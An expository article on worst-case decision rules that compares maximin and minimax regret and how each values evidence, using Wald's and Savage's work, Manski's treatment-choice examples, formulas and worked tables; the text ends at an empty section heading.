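# Minimax regret and the value of evidence in worst-case decision making

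## What do maximin and minimax regret ask a decision maker to do?

Maximin and minimax regret are worst-case rules for choosing an action when the decision maker does not know what the actions will lead to and has no probabilities for the possible results. Under maximin, the decision maker takes the action whose worst possible result is the least bad. Under minimax regret, they take the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a result falls short of the best that any available action would have achieved. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, built a general theory of decisions from data around a worst-case rule between 1939 and 1950. Leonard Savage, another statistician, restated that rule in terms of regret soon afterwards. Since about 2000, the econometrician Charles Manski has applied minimax regret to public policy, including medical treatment and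 climate. The two rules often lead to different actions, and they differ more sharply on the value of gathering evidence before acting.

### States, actions and welfare

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes a decision problem in three parts. The choice set $C$ lists the actions open to the decision maker. The state space $S$ lists the ways the world might be, as far as the decision maker knows. The welfare function $w(c,s)$ gives a number for how good the result of action $c$ is in state $s$. A decision maker who knew the true state could choose the action that maximises welfare in that state, but they know only that the true state is in $S$. Neither maximin nor minimax regret protects against a possibility that nobody has thought of, because it is not in $S$.

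Some choices are easy even so. An action $c$ is weakly dominated if some other action $d$ does at least as well in every state and better in at least one:

$$w(d,s)\ge w(c,s)\ \text{for all } s\in S,\qquad w(d,s)>w(c,s)\ \text{for some } s\in S.$$

Hardly anyone defends choosing a dominated action. The difficulty is choosing among the remaining actions, each of which is better than its rivals in some states and worse in others.

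A decision maker willing to put a probability distribution $\pi$ on the states can choose the action with the highest expected welfare, $\int w(c,s)\,d\pi$. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the decision maker has no credible probabilities for the states. The economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921, but the word "ambiguity" in this sense comes from Daniel Ellsberg. His best-known example, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, has one urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio and another with exactly 50 of each. Most people he informally asked preferred the second urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. No probabilities fit both preferences, because red and black in the first urn would each have to be less likely than one half.

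Maximin does without probabilities by scoring each action on its lowest welfare across the states and choosing the highest score:

$$\max_{c\in C}\ \min_{s\in S}\ w(c,s).$$

For minimax regret one first computes the regret of each action in each state, which is the welfare of the best available action in that state minus the welfare of the action taken:

$$R(c,s)=\max_{d\in C} w(d,s)-w(c,s).$$

The rule is then to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest:

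$$\min_{c\in C}\ \max_{s\in S}\ R(c,s).$$

Regret here is a measured shortfall, not a feeling. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, wrote "loss" instead. He thought "regret" was too charged with emotion and likely to suggest that people always find out afterwards what they missed, when often they never do. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes maximum regret as an action's greatest distance from optimality, which is probably the easiest way to remember the idea.

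### An old treatment and a new one

Suppose a hospital has an old treatment that cures 50% of patients with some disease. A new treatment cures 30% in the bad state and 90% in the good state, and nobody yet knows which state is the true one. Welfare is the share of patients cured.

| Welfare | Bad state | Good state | Lowest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New treatment | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

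Neither treatment dominates the other. Under maximin the hospital keeps the old one, which guarantees 0.5 where the new one guarantees only 0.3.

The regret for each entry is the best figure in its column minus that entry. The best figure in the bad state is 0.5, so the new treatment has a regret of 0.2 there. The best figure in the good state is 0.9, so the old treatment has a regret of 0.4 there.

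| Regret | Bad state | Good state | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old treatment | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| New treatment | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

If everyone must have the same treatment, a hospital that minimises maximum regret switches to the new one, because 0.2 is less than 0.4.

A maximin hospital ignores the 0.9 and would keep the old treatment even if the new one cured every patient in the good state. Under minimax regret, the hospital would go back to the old treatment if that figure fell below 0.7. A hospital that maximised expected welfare would need a probability for the good state, and would switch to the new treatment whenever that probability was above one third.

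The rules also differ in how they treat misfortunes that the choice cannot affect. Suppose that the good state, in which the new treatment works best, also involves a more severe strain of the disease, so that both treatments cure 45 percentage points fewer patients there. The old treatment then cures 5% in that state and the new one 45%. The gap between the treatments is still 0.4, so the regrets are unchanged. But the old treatment's lowest welfare falls to 0.05, and maximin now favours the new treatment. Savage makes the same point with a guessing game in which the player pays a tax or collects a bonus depending on the state. No guess can change the tax or the bonus, so neither affects the regrets.

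Maximin and minimax regret agree whenever the best achievable welfare is the same in every state, because regret is then a constant minus welfare. In the hospital's original problem, the best achievable welfare is 0.5 in one state and 0.9 in the other, so the two rules can recommend different choices.

### Choosing a mixture

The hospital has more than two options if it can mix them. Savage illustrates mixing by chance with a visitor to a rental library who can flip a coin to choose between two detective stories. A coin flip can lower maximum regret. For example, accepting an even-money bet of one unit on an event has a regret of 1 if the event doesn't happen, and declining the bet has a regret of 1 if it does. Flipping a fair coin to decide gives an expected regret of one half in either case.

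Someone reasoning from the worst case can gain from the coin, but someone who maximises expected welfare cannot, because an average of two expected values cannot exceed the larger of them.

A hospital can also mix by giving the new treatment to some patients and the old one to the rest. Manski (2022) points out in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that the mathematics is the same whether the fraction $\delta$ stands for the probability that everybody gets the new treatment or the share of patients who get it. Dividing the patients guarantees an intermediate result, whereas a single coin flip for everyone makes the hospital wholly right or wholly wrong and gives that result only on average. Suppose three patients in four get the new treatment. Regret is then $0.75\times0.2=0.15$ in the bad state and $0.25\times0.4=0.10$ in the good state. The maximum is 0.15, which is lower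 than the 0.2 from giving everyone the new treatment. The best split, given later, has a slightly lower maximum regret.

Manski shows that when there are two actions and it is ambiguous which is better, the minimax-regret choice is always a mixture. The maximin choice is a mixture only in some problems. It is not one in the hospital's case, because moving any patient to the new treatment lowers the cure rate in the bad state, which sets the guarantee. If instead one action yielded 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other action yielded the reverse, a half-and-half mixture would raise the guarantee from 0 to 0.5 and would be the maximin choice.

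### What evidence is worth

For someone who does have probabilities, the value of information is a standard quantity: the expected gain from being able to change the decision in light of what turns up. If $x$ is the result of an observation, its value is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{c}\ \mathbb{E}[w(c,s)\mid x]\Big]-\max_{c}\ \mathbb{E}[w(c,s)].$$

The left-hand term is what the person expects to get by looking first and then choosing. The right-hand term is what they expect from choosing now. (Analysts use other units as well. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the rise in expected utility from the most one should pay for the answer, which matters when the decision maker is averse to risk.)

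Suppose the hospital thinks the good and bad states are equally likely. Without evidence, it picks the new treatment and expects to cure 60% of patients. If it could learn the state for certain, it would use the old treatment in the bad state and the new one in the good state, and would expect to cure 70%, a gain of 10 percentage points.

Suppose the hospital can only run a trial that points to the correct state 80% of the time. After a favourable result, it stays with the new treatment and expects a cure rate of 0.78. After an unfavourable result, the new treatment's expected cure rate is 0.42, so the hospital goes back to the old one and gets 0.5. The average is 0.64, and the trial is worth 0.04. If the trial were correct only 60% of the time, the new treatment would still be ahead after an unfavourable result, at 0.54. The hospital would use the new treatment whatever the result, so the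 trial's value would be zero, even though it carries some information.

Savage gives a more everyday example, in which a shopper decides how many pounds of grapes to buy without knowing their quality. Without further information, the best choice is one pound, with an expected utility of 1. An observation with five possible outcomes, such as tasting a few grapes, lets the shopper buy anything from none to three pounds depending on the outcome. This raises the expected utility to about 1.26, so the observation is worth about 0.26. Perfect knowledge of the quality would raise the expected utility to 2.

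The value can never be negative in this setting because, as Savage puts it, "the person is free to ignore the observation." In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler explains that this argument assumes the information is free and the person expects to keep maximising expected utility, to keep the same preferences, and to update beliefs by the usual rule of conditional probability. Under these assumptions, free information has strictly positive expected value unless one action would be best whatever the result. The guarantee can fail in games, where other players react to what a player knows. Wheeler describes a game in which a player earns 2 when neither side knows the state and at most 1.5 when she alone knows it, because her opponent is aware that she knows and plays differently.

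A worst-case rule needs its own version of this quantity because it has no probabilities over states to average with. Wald's approach was to choose a plan before seeing the data. A plan $c(\cdot)$ assigns an action to every possible result $x$, and its performance in each state is its average welfare over repeated samples, $\mathbb{E}_s[w(c(x),s)]$. This average can be computed even under ambiguity, because the probabilities of the data are known for each state and only the probability of the state itself is missing. The regret of a plan in a given state is the best available welfare minus this average. With two treatments, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the welfare lost by choosing it. In the hospital's good state, it is 0.4 times the probability that the trial result leads the doctors to keep the old treatment.

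The value of evidence under each rule is then the improvement in whatever the rule guards. For maximin it is the rise in guaranteed welfare:

$$V_{\text{maximin}}=\max_{c(\cdot)}\min_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_s[w(c(x),s)]\;-\;\max_{c}\min_{s}\ w(c,s).$$

For minimax regret it is the fall in maximum regret:

$$V_{\text{regret}}=\min_{c}\max_{s}\ R(c,s)\;-\;\min_{c(\cdot)}\max_{s}\ R(c(\cdot),s).$$

Savage's argument carries over to both. A plan may prescribe the same action whatever the data show, so neither value can fall below zero.

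Comparing maximum regret with and without the data is fair only if the decision maker can mix actions in both cases. Manski notes that data can improve a decision in two ways, by carrying information about the state and by providing a way to randomize. A hospital that had to treat everyone alike, and had no other way to randomize, could lower its maximum regret by basing its choice on last week's lottery numbers. It would be odd to call those numbers evidence, so the figure for maximum regret without the data should already reflect the best mixture available.

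The value of evidence also depends on when it is measured. If the hospital learned that the good state was the true one, its guaranteed cure rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Manski gives formulas for such gains, measured after the evidence is in. But a hospital deciding whether to pay for a trial has to judge before it knows the result, and both definitions above evaluate a plan from that earlier point, across every state on the original list. A real trial seldom rules out a state anyway, because a run of good results is possible, though unlikely, even when the new treatment is worse.

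The choice between maximin and minimax regret matters when people learn from data of unknown quality. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) consider someone who sees a series of signals without knowing how reliable they are. They adopt minimax regret, and explain that under maximin the worst case would always be a worthless source, so the person would ignore the data. Savage made much the same complaint about maximin in the 1950s.

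## Why did Savage say that maximin ignores evidence?

Wald developed his statistics partly in response to wasted data. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain complained to statisticians at Columbia University that tests of naval shells went on long after any experienced ordnance officer could see which method of firing was better. Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage* how Wald answered in 1943 with a test that lets the experimenter stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Savage, who worked in the same research group, noticed that the worst-case rule in Wald's theory, taken literally, could make any amount of data useless, which was awkward given the theory's origins.

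Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, reviewed Wald's book *Statistical Decision Functions*, published the year before. Wald's rule was to minimise the maximum loss, but "loss" was ambiguous. If it means negative income, which is welfare with the sign reversed, the rule is the same as maximin. Savage used it to mean regret. The two meanings coincide when the best achievable welfare is zero in every state, and Wald treated such problems as typical. Savage had thought the regret version was Wald's own idea until Wald told him otherwise.

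Wald offered little argument for either version. In a passage that Giocoli quotes, he said only that since nobody knows which state Nature has chosen, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted the experimenter to do badly. Savage called the negative-income version ultrapessimistic and wrote that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested." He also objected that an ultrapessimist can behave, after any amount of experiment, exactly as they would have in complete ignorance. An ordinary pessimist, who thinks the bad state very likely, will still change their mind if the evidence is good enough.

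### The ladder

In an example from Savage's 1954 book, someone about to climb a ladder wonders whether it is defective. They can throw it away and buy another, which lowers their utility by 1, or they can use it. If they use it, they gain 1 if the ladder is sound and suffer an injury worth −10 if it isn't.

| Welfare | Defective | Sound | Lowest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | −1 | −1 | −1 |
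| Use it | −10 | 1 | −10 |

Under maximin the person throws the ladder away, which seems reasonable enough. Now suppose they can test it for free, with a test that passes every sound ladder and only one defective ladder in a hundred. Someone who uses the ladder if it passes gets 1 when it is sound. When it is defective they get, on average,

$$0.99\times(-1)+0.01\times(-10)=-1.09.$$

That is below the −1 they could have guaranteed by throwing the ladder away untested, so under maximin they throw it away even if it passes the test. Even a test that missed only one defective ladder in a million wouldn't change their choice. Savage thought this absurd and concluded that the negative-income rule was "utterly untenable for statistics".

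Savage's statement that no observation, however relevant, would influence the person is slightly too strong for one case, a test that never errs. Following such a test yields −1 if the ladder is defective and 1 if it is sound, so it guarantees −1, just as throwing the ladder away does. Maximin therefore allows the person to follow the test, and they have good reason to, since following it is never worse than throwing the ladder away and sometimes better. They still wouldn't pay a penny for the test, because any fee would push the guarantee below −1.

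The hospital is in the same position. It is choosing between the old treatment, which cures 50% of patients in either state, and the new one, which cures 30% in one state and 90% in the other. The table gives the average cure rate for several plans.

| Plan | Bad state | Good state | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old treatment regardless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follow a trial that is right 80% of the time | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
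| Follow a trial that is right 99% of the time | 0.498 | 0.896 | 0.498 |
| Follow a perfect test | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A free and perfect test leaves the guarantee at 0.5, so it has no value under maximin. The 99% trial is more striking because the hospital would refuse to act on it. It would keep the old treatment, giving up almost 40 percentage points in the good state to avoid losing a fifth of a point in the bad one. A hospital certain of the bad state would make the same choice, and that certainty is hard to defend in someone who claims to have no probabilities.

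*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) gives the argument for any two treatments. Let $a$ be the treatment with the higher minimum, $\alpha_L$, and let $b$ be the other. Suppose that in some state $a$ yields $\alpha_L$ and $b$ yields less. A plan that switches to $b$ after some results has a positive chance of doing so in that state, so its average there is below $\alpha_L$. Always choosing $a$, regardless of the data, guarantees at least $\alpha_L$, so it is the only maximin plan.

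The argument depends on judging a plan by its average, but the same paper also considers quantiles, such as the median over repeated trials. In the bad state, a hospital that follows the 99% trial wrongly switches only once in a hundred trials, so its median cure rate is 0.5, the same as if it had ignored the trial. Following the trial is therefore also a maximin plan by this measure. But it doesn't raise the guaranteed median, so the hospital would still pay nothing for the trial.

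Savage was judging maximin as a general theory of how to use data, and in problems like these a maximin decision maker has no reason to collect any. A defender of maximin can reply that the caution is deliberate. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls the criterion "intentionally ultra-conservative", and a decision maker who cannot accept an average below 50% in any state has no use for a trial that might mislead them. But that seems to describe only a few real decisions.

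### A theorem about the status quo

Manski proved in 2004 that a maximin decision maker ignores the data when choosing between an innovation and a status quo whose average result is already known. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) extends this result to cases where the status quo is uncertain as well.

In their setting, a policy maker decides what share of a population gets a new policy, and the rest keep the status quo. Write $W(0,\theta)$ for welfare in state $\theta$ if everyone keeps the status quo, and $W(1,\theta)$ for welfare if everyone gets the new policy. Overall welfare is the average of the two, weighted by the share of the population under each policy. The data are estimates with normally distributed errors of known size, and they may be uninformative about some of what matters for the decision.

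The theorem has two conditions. There must be some state in which the new policy is no better than the status quo, and the status quo's lowest welfare over those states must equal its lowest welfare over all states:

$$\inf_{\theta} W(0,\theta)\;=\;\inf_{\theta:\,W(1,\theta)\le W(0,\theta)} W(0,\theta).$$

(The symbol inf means the lowest value, or the limit the values approach if they never reach it.) Under these conditions, one maximin plan is to keep the status quo whatever the data show.

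In states where the new policy is no better than the status quo, no plan can beat the status quo, so no plan can guarantee more than the status quo's lowest welfare in those states. By assumption, that is also its lowest welfare in any state, so a policy maker can guarantee at least that much by never switching. This proof holds for any sample size and doesn't depend on the assumption of normal errors.

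One of their examples is a government that has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and knows a limit on how much the effect can differ between countries with different characteristics. The status quo has a value of zero. Under maximin, the government can guarantee zero by never adopting the policy, and no plan guarantees more, however good the results were elsewhere. Favourable estimates make a harmful effect at home less plausible, but they do not remove it from the possible states.

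The theorem establishes that ignoring the data is optimal, but not always that it is the only optimum. Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that when the status quo and the new policy could both turn out arbitrarily badly, every plan is typically a maximin plan, since all of them share the same dreadful worst case. A policy maker in that position gets no help from maximin at all. (In the same setting they find minimax-regret plans that do respond to the data, though sometimes there are infinitely many.)

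### When maximin does value evidence

Savage's claim that maximin ignores evidence does not hold for every problem. Suppose project A pays 10 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, while project B pays 0 and 8.

| Choice | State 1 | State 2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Project B | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Half in each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Perfect information | 10 | 8 | 8 |

If a share $q$ of the money goes to A, the payoff is $10q$ in state 1 and $8-6q$ in state 2. The worst-case payoff is highest at $q=\tfrac12$, where it is 5. Someone who could learn the state before choosing would guarantee 8, so perfect information is worth 3 under maximin.

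Here a maximin decision maker would also pay something for an imperfect test, as long as it is more accurate than a coin toss. Following a test that is right with probability $r$ yields $10r$ on average in state 1 and $2+6r$ in state 2, and both averages exceed 5 when $r$ is greater than one half.

According to Manski, mixing can help under maximin only when the two options' lowest payoffs cannot occur in the same state. A does its worst in state 2 and B in state 1, but the hospital's two treatments both do their worst in the bad state.

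The same difference matters for evidence. Suppose both actions are at their lowest in one state. Even a person who knew that this was the true state could do no better than the higher of the two minimums, and maximin already guarantees that much. With only two states, and neither action dominated, the reverse also holds: perfect information has a positive value whenever the two worst results fall in different states. For any number of states and actions, its value under maximin is

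$$\min_{s}\max_{c}\,w(c,s)\;-\;\max_{c}\min_{s}\,w(c,s),$$

where $c$ ranges over mixtures too. This is zero exactly when some action or mixture has its lowest welfare in a state where nothing else would do better. The old treatment fits that description, because it yields 0.5 in the bad state, never yields less, and is the better treatment there.

A small change in the facts can move a problem from one group to the other. The more severe strain, for example, cuts the cure rates in the good state to 5% and 45%. The best mixture, which gives the new treatment to three patients in four, now guarantees a cure rate of 35%, while a perfect test guarantees 45%. The test is therefore now worth 10 percentage points under maximin, although the regrets haven't changed. The theorem's condition on the status quo's lowest welfare fails because the status quo now does worst in a state where switching would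 help.

If we measure the same results as gains over the old treatment, the old treatment scores 0 in both states and the new one scores −0.2 and 0.4. The guarantee is 0 with or without the test, so the test is again worthless. Setting the status quo at zero, as in the example of the government, makes no difference under minimax regret, but under maximin it can determine whether evidence has any value.

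This narrows Savage's objection, but the objection still applies to common problems. A maximin decision maker sees no value in data whenever the status quo has a known result and the alternative might be worse.

### Savage's case for regret, and his doubts

Savage thought that the charge did not apply to minimax regret. The ladder example shows why, because minimax regret counts the waste of a good ladder, which a test can prevent. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, throwing away a defective one has none, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. Without a test, the person does best to use the ladder with probability 2/11, which brings the maximum regret down to about 1.64. If they follow the test that misses one defective ladder in a hundred, their regret is 0.09 when the ladder is defective and zero when it is sound.

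Savage took another example from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. A person watches $n$ tosses of a coin with unknown bias and then names a number $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. They pay a fine of $(1-\hat p)^2$ if the next toss is heads and $\hat p^2$ if it is tails. If they name one half, the fine is always 1/4. If the coin is fair, the average fine for any other number is higher, so under maximin the person names one half even after a thousand heads in a row.

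But when the true chance of heads is $p$, a fine of $p(1-p)$ is unavoidable on average, and regret leaves it out. What remains is $(\hat p-p)^2$. The smallest achievable maximum of its average is

$$\frac{1}{4(1+\sqrt n)^2},$$

which falls from 0.25 with no tosses to about 0.002 with a hundred.

Savage also showed that any relevant observation lowers maximum regret in what he considered the most typical kind of problem. Giovanni Parmigiani replied in 1992 that some relevant experiments have no value under minimax regret too. Sadler (2015) only partly accepts this reply in *Minimax and the value of information*.

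Savage never thought minimax regret was the right rule for every problem. One of his counterexamples was an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, a person tosses a fair coin to decide which side of the bet to take, but Savage expected his readers in 1954 to see that betting against obsolescence was a sound investment.

Savage had a subtler worry about estimating the coin's bias. Minimising maximum regret requires pulling the observed frequency of heads slightly towards one half. With 100,000 tosses, this lowers the average squared error by about 0.6% if the coin is exactly fair. If the true chance of heads is more than about 0.04 away from one half, the unadjusted frequency is more accurate, and it has no error for a coin that always lands heads. Most people would accept slightly more error near one half in exchange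 for less error elsewhere. Savage considered this a valid objection to the minimax regret rule, which he called "at best a rule of thumb". He also accepted Herman Chernoff's point that adding an option can change which of the other options a person picks under the rule.

Savage was most willing to use the minimax regret rule when the maximum regret was small compared with what other actions put at risk, and he thought cheap observation usually made it small. He also saw a use for the rule in groups. Suppose Peter is certain that 55% of voters backed a measure, Paul is certain that 55% opposed it, and they must place one joint bet on the majority. If they agree beforehand to go by a random sample of 1,001 ballots, the larger of their expected losses, each calculated from the man's own belief, falls from 0.5 to about 0.0008, even if neither changes his mind.

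Savage later lost hope in the rule. Giocoli quotes his 1961 description of the minimax theory of statistics as "an acknowledged failure". In the preface to the 1972 edition of his book, Savage counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had once hoped to justify, and he made no exception for minimax regret. By then he thought a decision maker should assign personal probabilities to the states.

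## How much is evidence worth to someone who minimises maximum regret?

In Savage's ladder example, the test lowers maximum regret from about 1.64 to 0.09 or slightly less. Someone using minimax regret would therefore give up about 1.55 units of utility for the test, while someone using maximin would give up nothing. When there are only two actions, a short formula gives the maximum regret without a test, and the value of a perfect test follows from it.

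### The price of a perfect test

Call the actions $a$ and $b$, and let $\delta$ be the share of people who get $b$. Let $M_a$ be the largest advantage that $a$ has over $b$ in any state, and let $M_b$ be the largest advantage that $b$ has over $a$. In states where $a$ is better, regret is at most $\delta M_a$, because only the people who got $b$ have lost anything. In states where $b$ is better, it is at most $(1-\delta)M_b$. A larger $\delta$ raises one of these figures and lowers the other, so the maximum is smallest when they are equal. Manski gives the solution:

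$$\delta^*=\frac{M_b}{M_a+M_b},\qquad R^*=\frac{M_aM_b}{M_a+M_b}.$$

For the hospital, let $a$ be the old treatment and $b$ the new one. The old treatment is better by 0.2 in the bad state, and the new one is better by 0.4 in the good state. The best split gives the new treatment to two thirds of patients, for a maximum regret of $0.08/0.6\approx0.133$. A perfect test would reduce regret to zero in both states, so it is worth 0.133, or about 13 extra cures per hundred patients.

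Compared with the split the hospital would use without the test, testing raises the cure rate from 36.7% to 50% in the bad state and from 76.7% to 90% in the good state.

Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, imagines a policy maker who has to compensate everyone who got the wrong treatment for what they lost. Maximum regret is the most the policy maker could owe, and the value of evidence is how much it reduces that amount.

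The value of a perfect test depends mostly on the smaller of the two possible mistakes. If the new treatment cured everyone in the good state, $M_b$ would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, but the value of the test would rise only from 0.133 to 0.143. If instead it cured only 20% of patients in the bad state, $M_a$ would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and the value would rise to 0.171. As long as $M_a$ is 0.2, the value stays below 0.2 however well the new treatment works in the good state, because the hospital can always limit its regret to 0.2 by giving everyone the new treatment.

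Perfect information is never worth more under maximin than under minimax regret. The minimax-regret mixture falls short of the best available welfare by at most $R^*$ in every state, so it guarantees at least $\min_s\max_c w(c,s)-R^*$. A maximin decision maker can therefore guarantee that much without evidence. Perfect information raises the guarantee only to $\min_s\max_c w(c,s)$, a gain of at most $R^*$, which is its value under minimax regret. The two values can be close. In the choice between projects A and B, where $M_a$ is 10 and $M_b$ is 6, perfect information is worth 3 under maximin and $60/16=3.75$ under minimax regret.

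### Evidence that rules states out

A perfect test is an extreme case of evidence that shortens the list of possible states. Manski considers a more general case, in which the decision maker learns the probability distribution $Q$ that generates the data, which is everything that unlimited data of that kind could show. The decision maker can then rule out any state that would have produced a different distribution, which shortens the original list $S$ to $S(Q)$.

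Write $\alpha_L$ and $\beta_L$ for the lowest welfare of actions $a$ and $b$ over a list of states. If both actions do their worst in the same state, the maximin value of learning $Q$ is

$$\max[\alpha_L(Q),\beta_L(Q)]-\max[\alpha_L(S),\beta_L(S)].$$

For minimax regret, Manski's expression is

$$\frac{M_a(Q)M_b(Q)}{M_a(Q)+M_b(Q)}-\frac{M_a(S)M_b(S)}{M_a(S)+M_b(S)}.$$

The maximin expression is never negative, because removing states cannot lower a minimum, and the minimax-regret expression is never positive, because removing states cannot raise a maximum. A maximin decision maker wants a higher minimum and someone who minimises maximum regret wants a lower maximum, so the evidence makes neither of them worse off. For the person who minimises maximum regret, the value of the evidence is the fall in maximum regret, which is the second expression with its sign reversed. If the remaining states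 all favour one action, one of the $M$s is zero and no regret is left.

Both expressions apply to someone who already knows $Q$. Someone deciding whether to collect the data doesn't know it yet, and Manski shows that the value of the data to them lies between the smallest and largest gains the data might bring. It equals the smallest. A plan can prescribe a separate action for each possible finding, so the worst case for the whole plan is the worst case after the least helpful finding.

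Suppose the new treatment's cure rate could be anything from 30% to 90%, and a large patient registry would show whether it is above 60%.

| Finding | Gain under maximin | Gain under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 0.1 | 0.133 |
| 60% or below | 0 | 0.067 |
| Value before the finding is known | 0 | 0.067 |

If the rate is above 60%, the new treatment is certainly better and the hospital's maximum regret falls to zero. If the rate is 60% or below, $M_b$ falls to 0.1 and the maximum regret falls from 0.133 to 0.067. The registry is therefore worth at least 0.067 whatever the result. Under maximin, it is worth something only if the result is good, which a hospital using maximin cannot count on.

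### Evidence that rules nothing out

Manski points out that a sample seldom shortens the list of possible states. A trial that is right 80% of the time is therefore valuable only because it makes the decision maker more likely to choose the right treatment in each state.

Suppose that the hospital gives everyone the new treatment after a favourable result, and gives it to a share $q$ of patients after an unfavourable one. In the bad state, the average share of patients who wrongly get the new treatment is $0.2+0.8q$. In the good state, the average share who wrongly get the old one is $0.2(1-q)$. The regrets are

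$$0.2\,(0.2+0.8q)=0.04+0.16q\quad\text{and}\quad 0.4\times0.2\,(1-q)=0.08-0.08q.$$

They are equal when $q$ is one sixth, which gives a maximum regret of 0.067.

| Plan | Regret in the bad state | Regret in the good state |
|---|---|---|
| No trial, new treatment for two thirds | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Follow the trial | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Follow the trial, but give one sixth the new treatment after an unfavourable result | 0.067 | 0.067 |

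The trial is therefore worth 0.067, half as much as a perfect test. The hospital gives some patients the new treatment even after an unfavourable result because missing a good treatment causes twice as much regret as adopting a bad one.

If the trial is right with probability $r$, the same calculation gives a lowest achievable maximum regret of $0.4(1-r)/(2-r)$. The next table compares the resulting values with those for a hospital that thinks the two states equally likely and maximises expected welfare.

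| Trial is right | Maximin | Equal probabilities | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 80% of the time | 0 | 0.040 | 0.067 |
| 99% of the time | 0 | 0.097 | 0.129 |
| Always | 0 | 0.100 | 0.133 |

Even a very weak trial has some value under minimax regret here. Starting from the two-thirds split, the hospital can give the new treatment to slightly more patients after a favourable result and slightly fewer after an unfavourable one. Favourable results are more common in the good state, so on average more patients get the new treatment in that state and fewer get it in the bad state. Both regrets fall. (With three states, a small adjustment of this kind may not lower every regret that matters, and relevant evidence can be worthless.)

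All this assumes that the hospital chooses a plan before the trial and keeps to it. If it instead waits for the result and then applies minimax regret afresh, $M_a$ and $M_b$ are unchanged, because the result hasn't ruled out either state. The hospital therefore gives the new treatment to two thirds of patients whatever the result.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe the same problem in terms of probabilities. Someone who starts with every possible prior and updates each one ends up with the same set, as long as the data could have occurred in every state. For a similar reason, Che and colleagues judge a rule before the data arrive. They note that maximum regret would not fall as the sample grew if the worst data source could be chosen separately for each result.

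One practical shortcut is to drop the states outside a confidence set and apply minimax regret to the rest. Manski allows that this may be convenient, but says Wald's theory doesn't justify treating those states as impossible. The shortcut is itself a plan, so its regret has to be calculated across all the original states.

### Why the two rules differ

Statisticians often solve worst-case problems by imagining a game against an opponent, called Nature, who chooses probabilities for the states. Lim and Park set out this game for both maximin, where Nature tries to make welfare low, and minimax regret, where Nature tries to make regret high. If the game has an equilibrium, Nature's choice is a least favourable prior, and the worst-case plan maximises expected welfare under that prior. Both rules therefore use evidence as someone with a prior would, but the prior is different for each rule.

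Under maximin, Nature can put all the weight on the bad state. The hospital then gets at most 0.5, however much evidence it has. Someone certain of the bad state would keep the old treatment after any trial result, so no trial is worth anything to them. (Without a trial, any probability up to one third for the good state also holds the hospital to 0.5. But if a perfect test is available, only certainty of the bad state does.)

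A hospital that knew the state would choose the right treatment and have no regret, so under minimax regret Nature gains nothing by making the state certain. If the good state has probability $\pi$, the expected regret is $0.4\pi$ for the old treatment and $0.2(1-\pi)$ for the new one. The hospital would choose the treatment with the lower expected regret, so Nature maximises that regret by making the two equal, which happens when $\pi$ is one third. Each treatment then has an expected regret of 0.133, and knowing the true state would be worth more to the hospital than at any other value of $\pi$.

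For someone who assigns probabilities to the unknown facts, the expected regret from choosing now equals the expected value of perfect information. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) notes that the two names come from different fields, and shows that the quantity depends on how strongly the best decision changes with the unknown facts. For the hospital, the value depends on $\pi$ as follows.

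| Probability of the good state | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a perfect test | 0 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0 |
| Value of the 80% trial | 0 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected regret left after the trial | 0 | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0 |

Without evidence, minimax regret is 0.133, the highest value in the perfect test's row. This is the most that perfect information could be worth to anyone, whatever their probabilities. With the trial, minimax regret falls to 0.067, the highest value in the bottom row.

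The least favourable prior probability of the good state moves from one third to two thirds when the trial becomes available. Lim and Park stress that a least favourable prior depends on the decision problem, including the available data, and need not represent anyone's beliefs. Starting from two thirds, an unfavourable result lowers the probability of the good state to one third, where the treatments are tied again. All splits of patients between the treatments are then equally good under this prior, so giving the new treatment to one sixth of patients is consistent with it.

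Because the prior changes, the trial's value under minimax regret differs from its value under either prior. The trial is worth 0.067 under minimax regret, 0.08 to someone who starts with a prior of one third, and nothing to someone who starts at two thirds.

Least favourable priors also explain why evidence sometimes has value under maximin. For projects A and B, the least favourable prior gives state 1 a probability of three eighths, which limits expected welfare to 5. The two projects are then tied, as they are under minimax regret, and information can break the tie.

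### Paying for evidence

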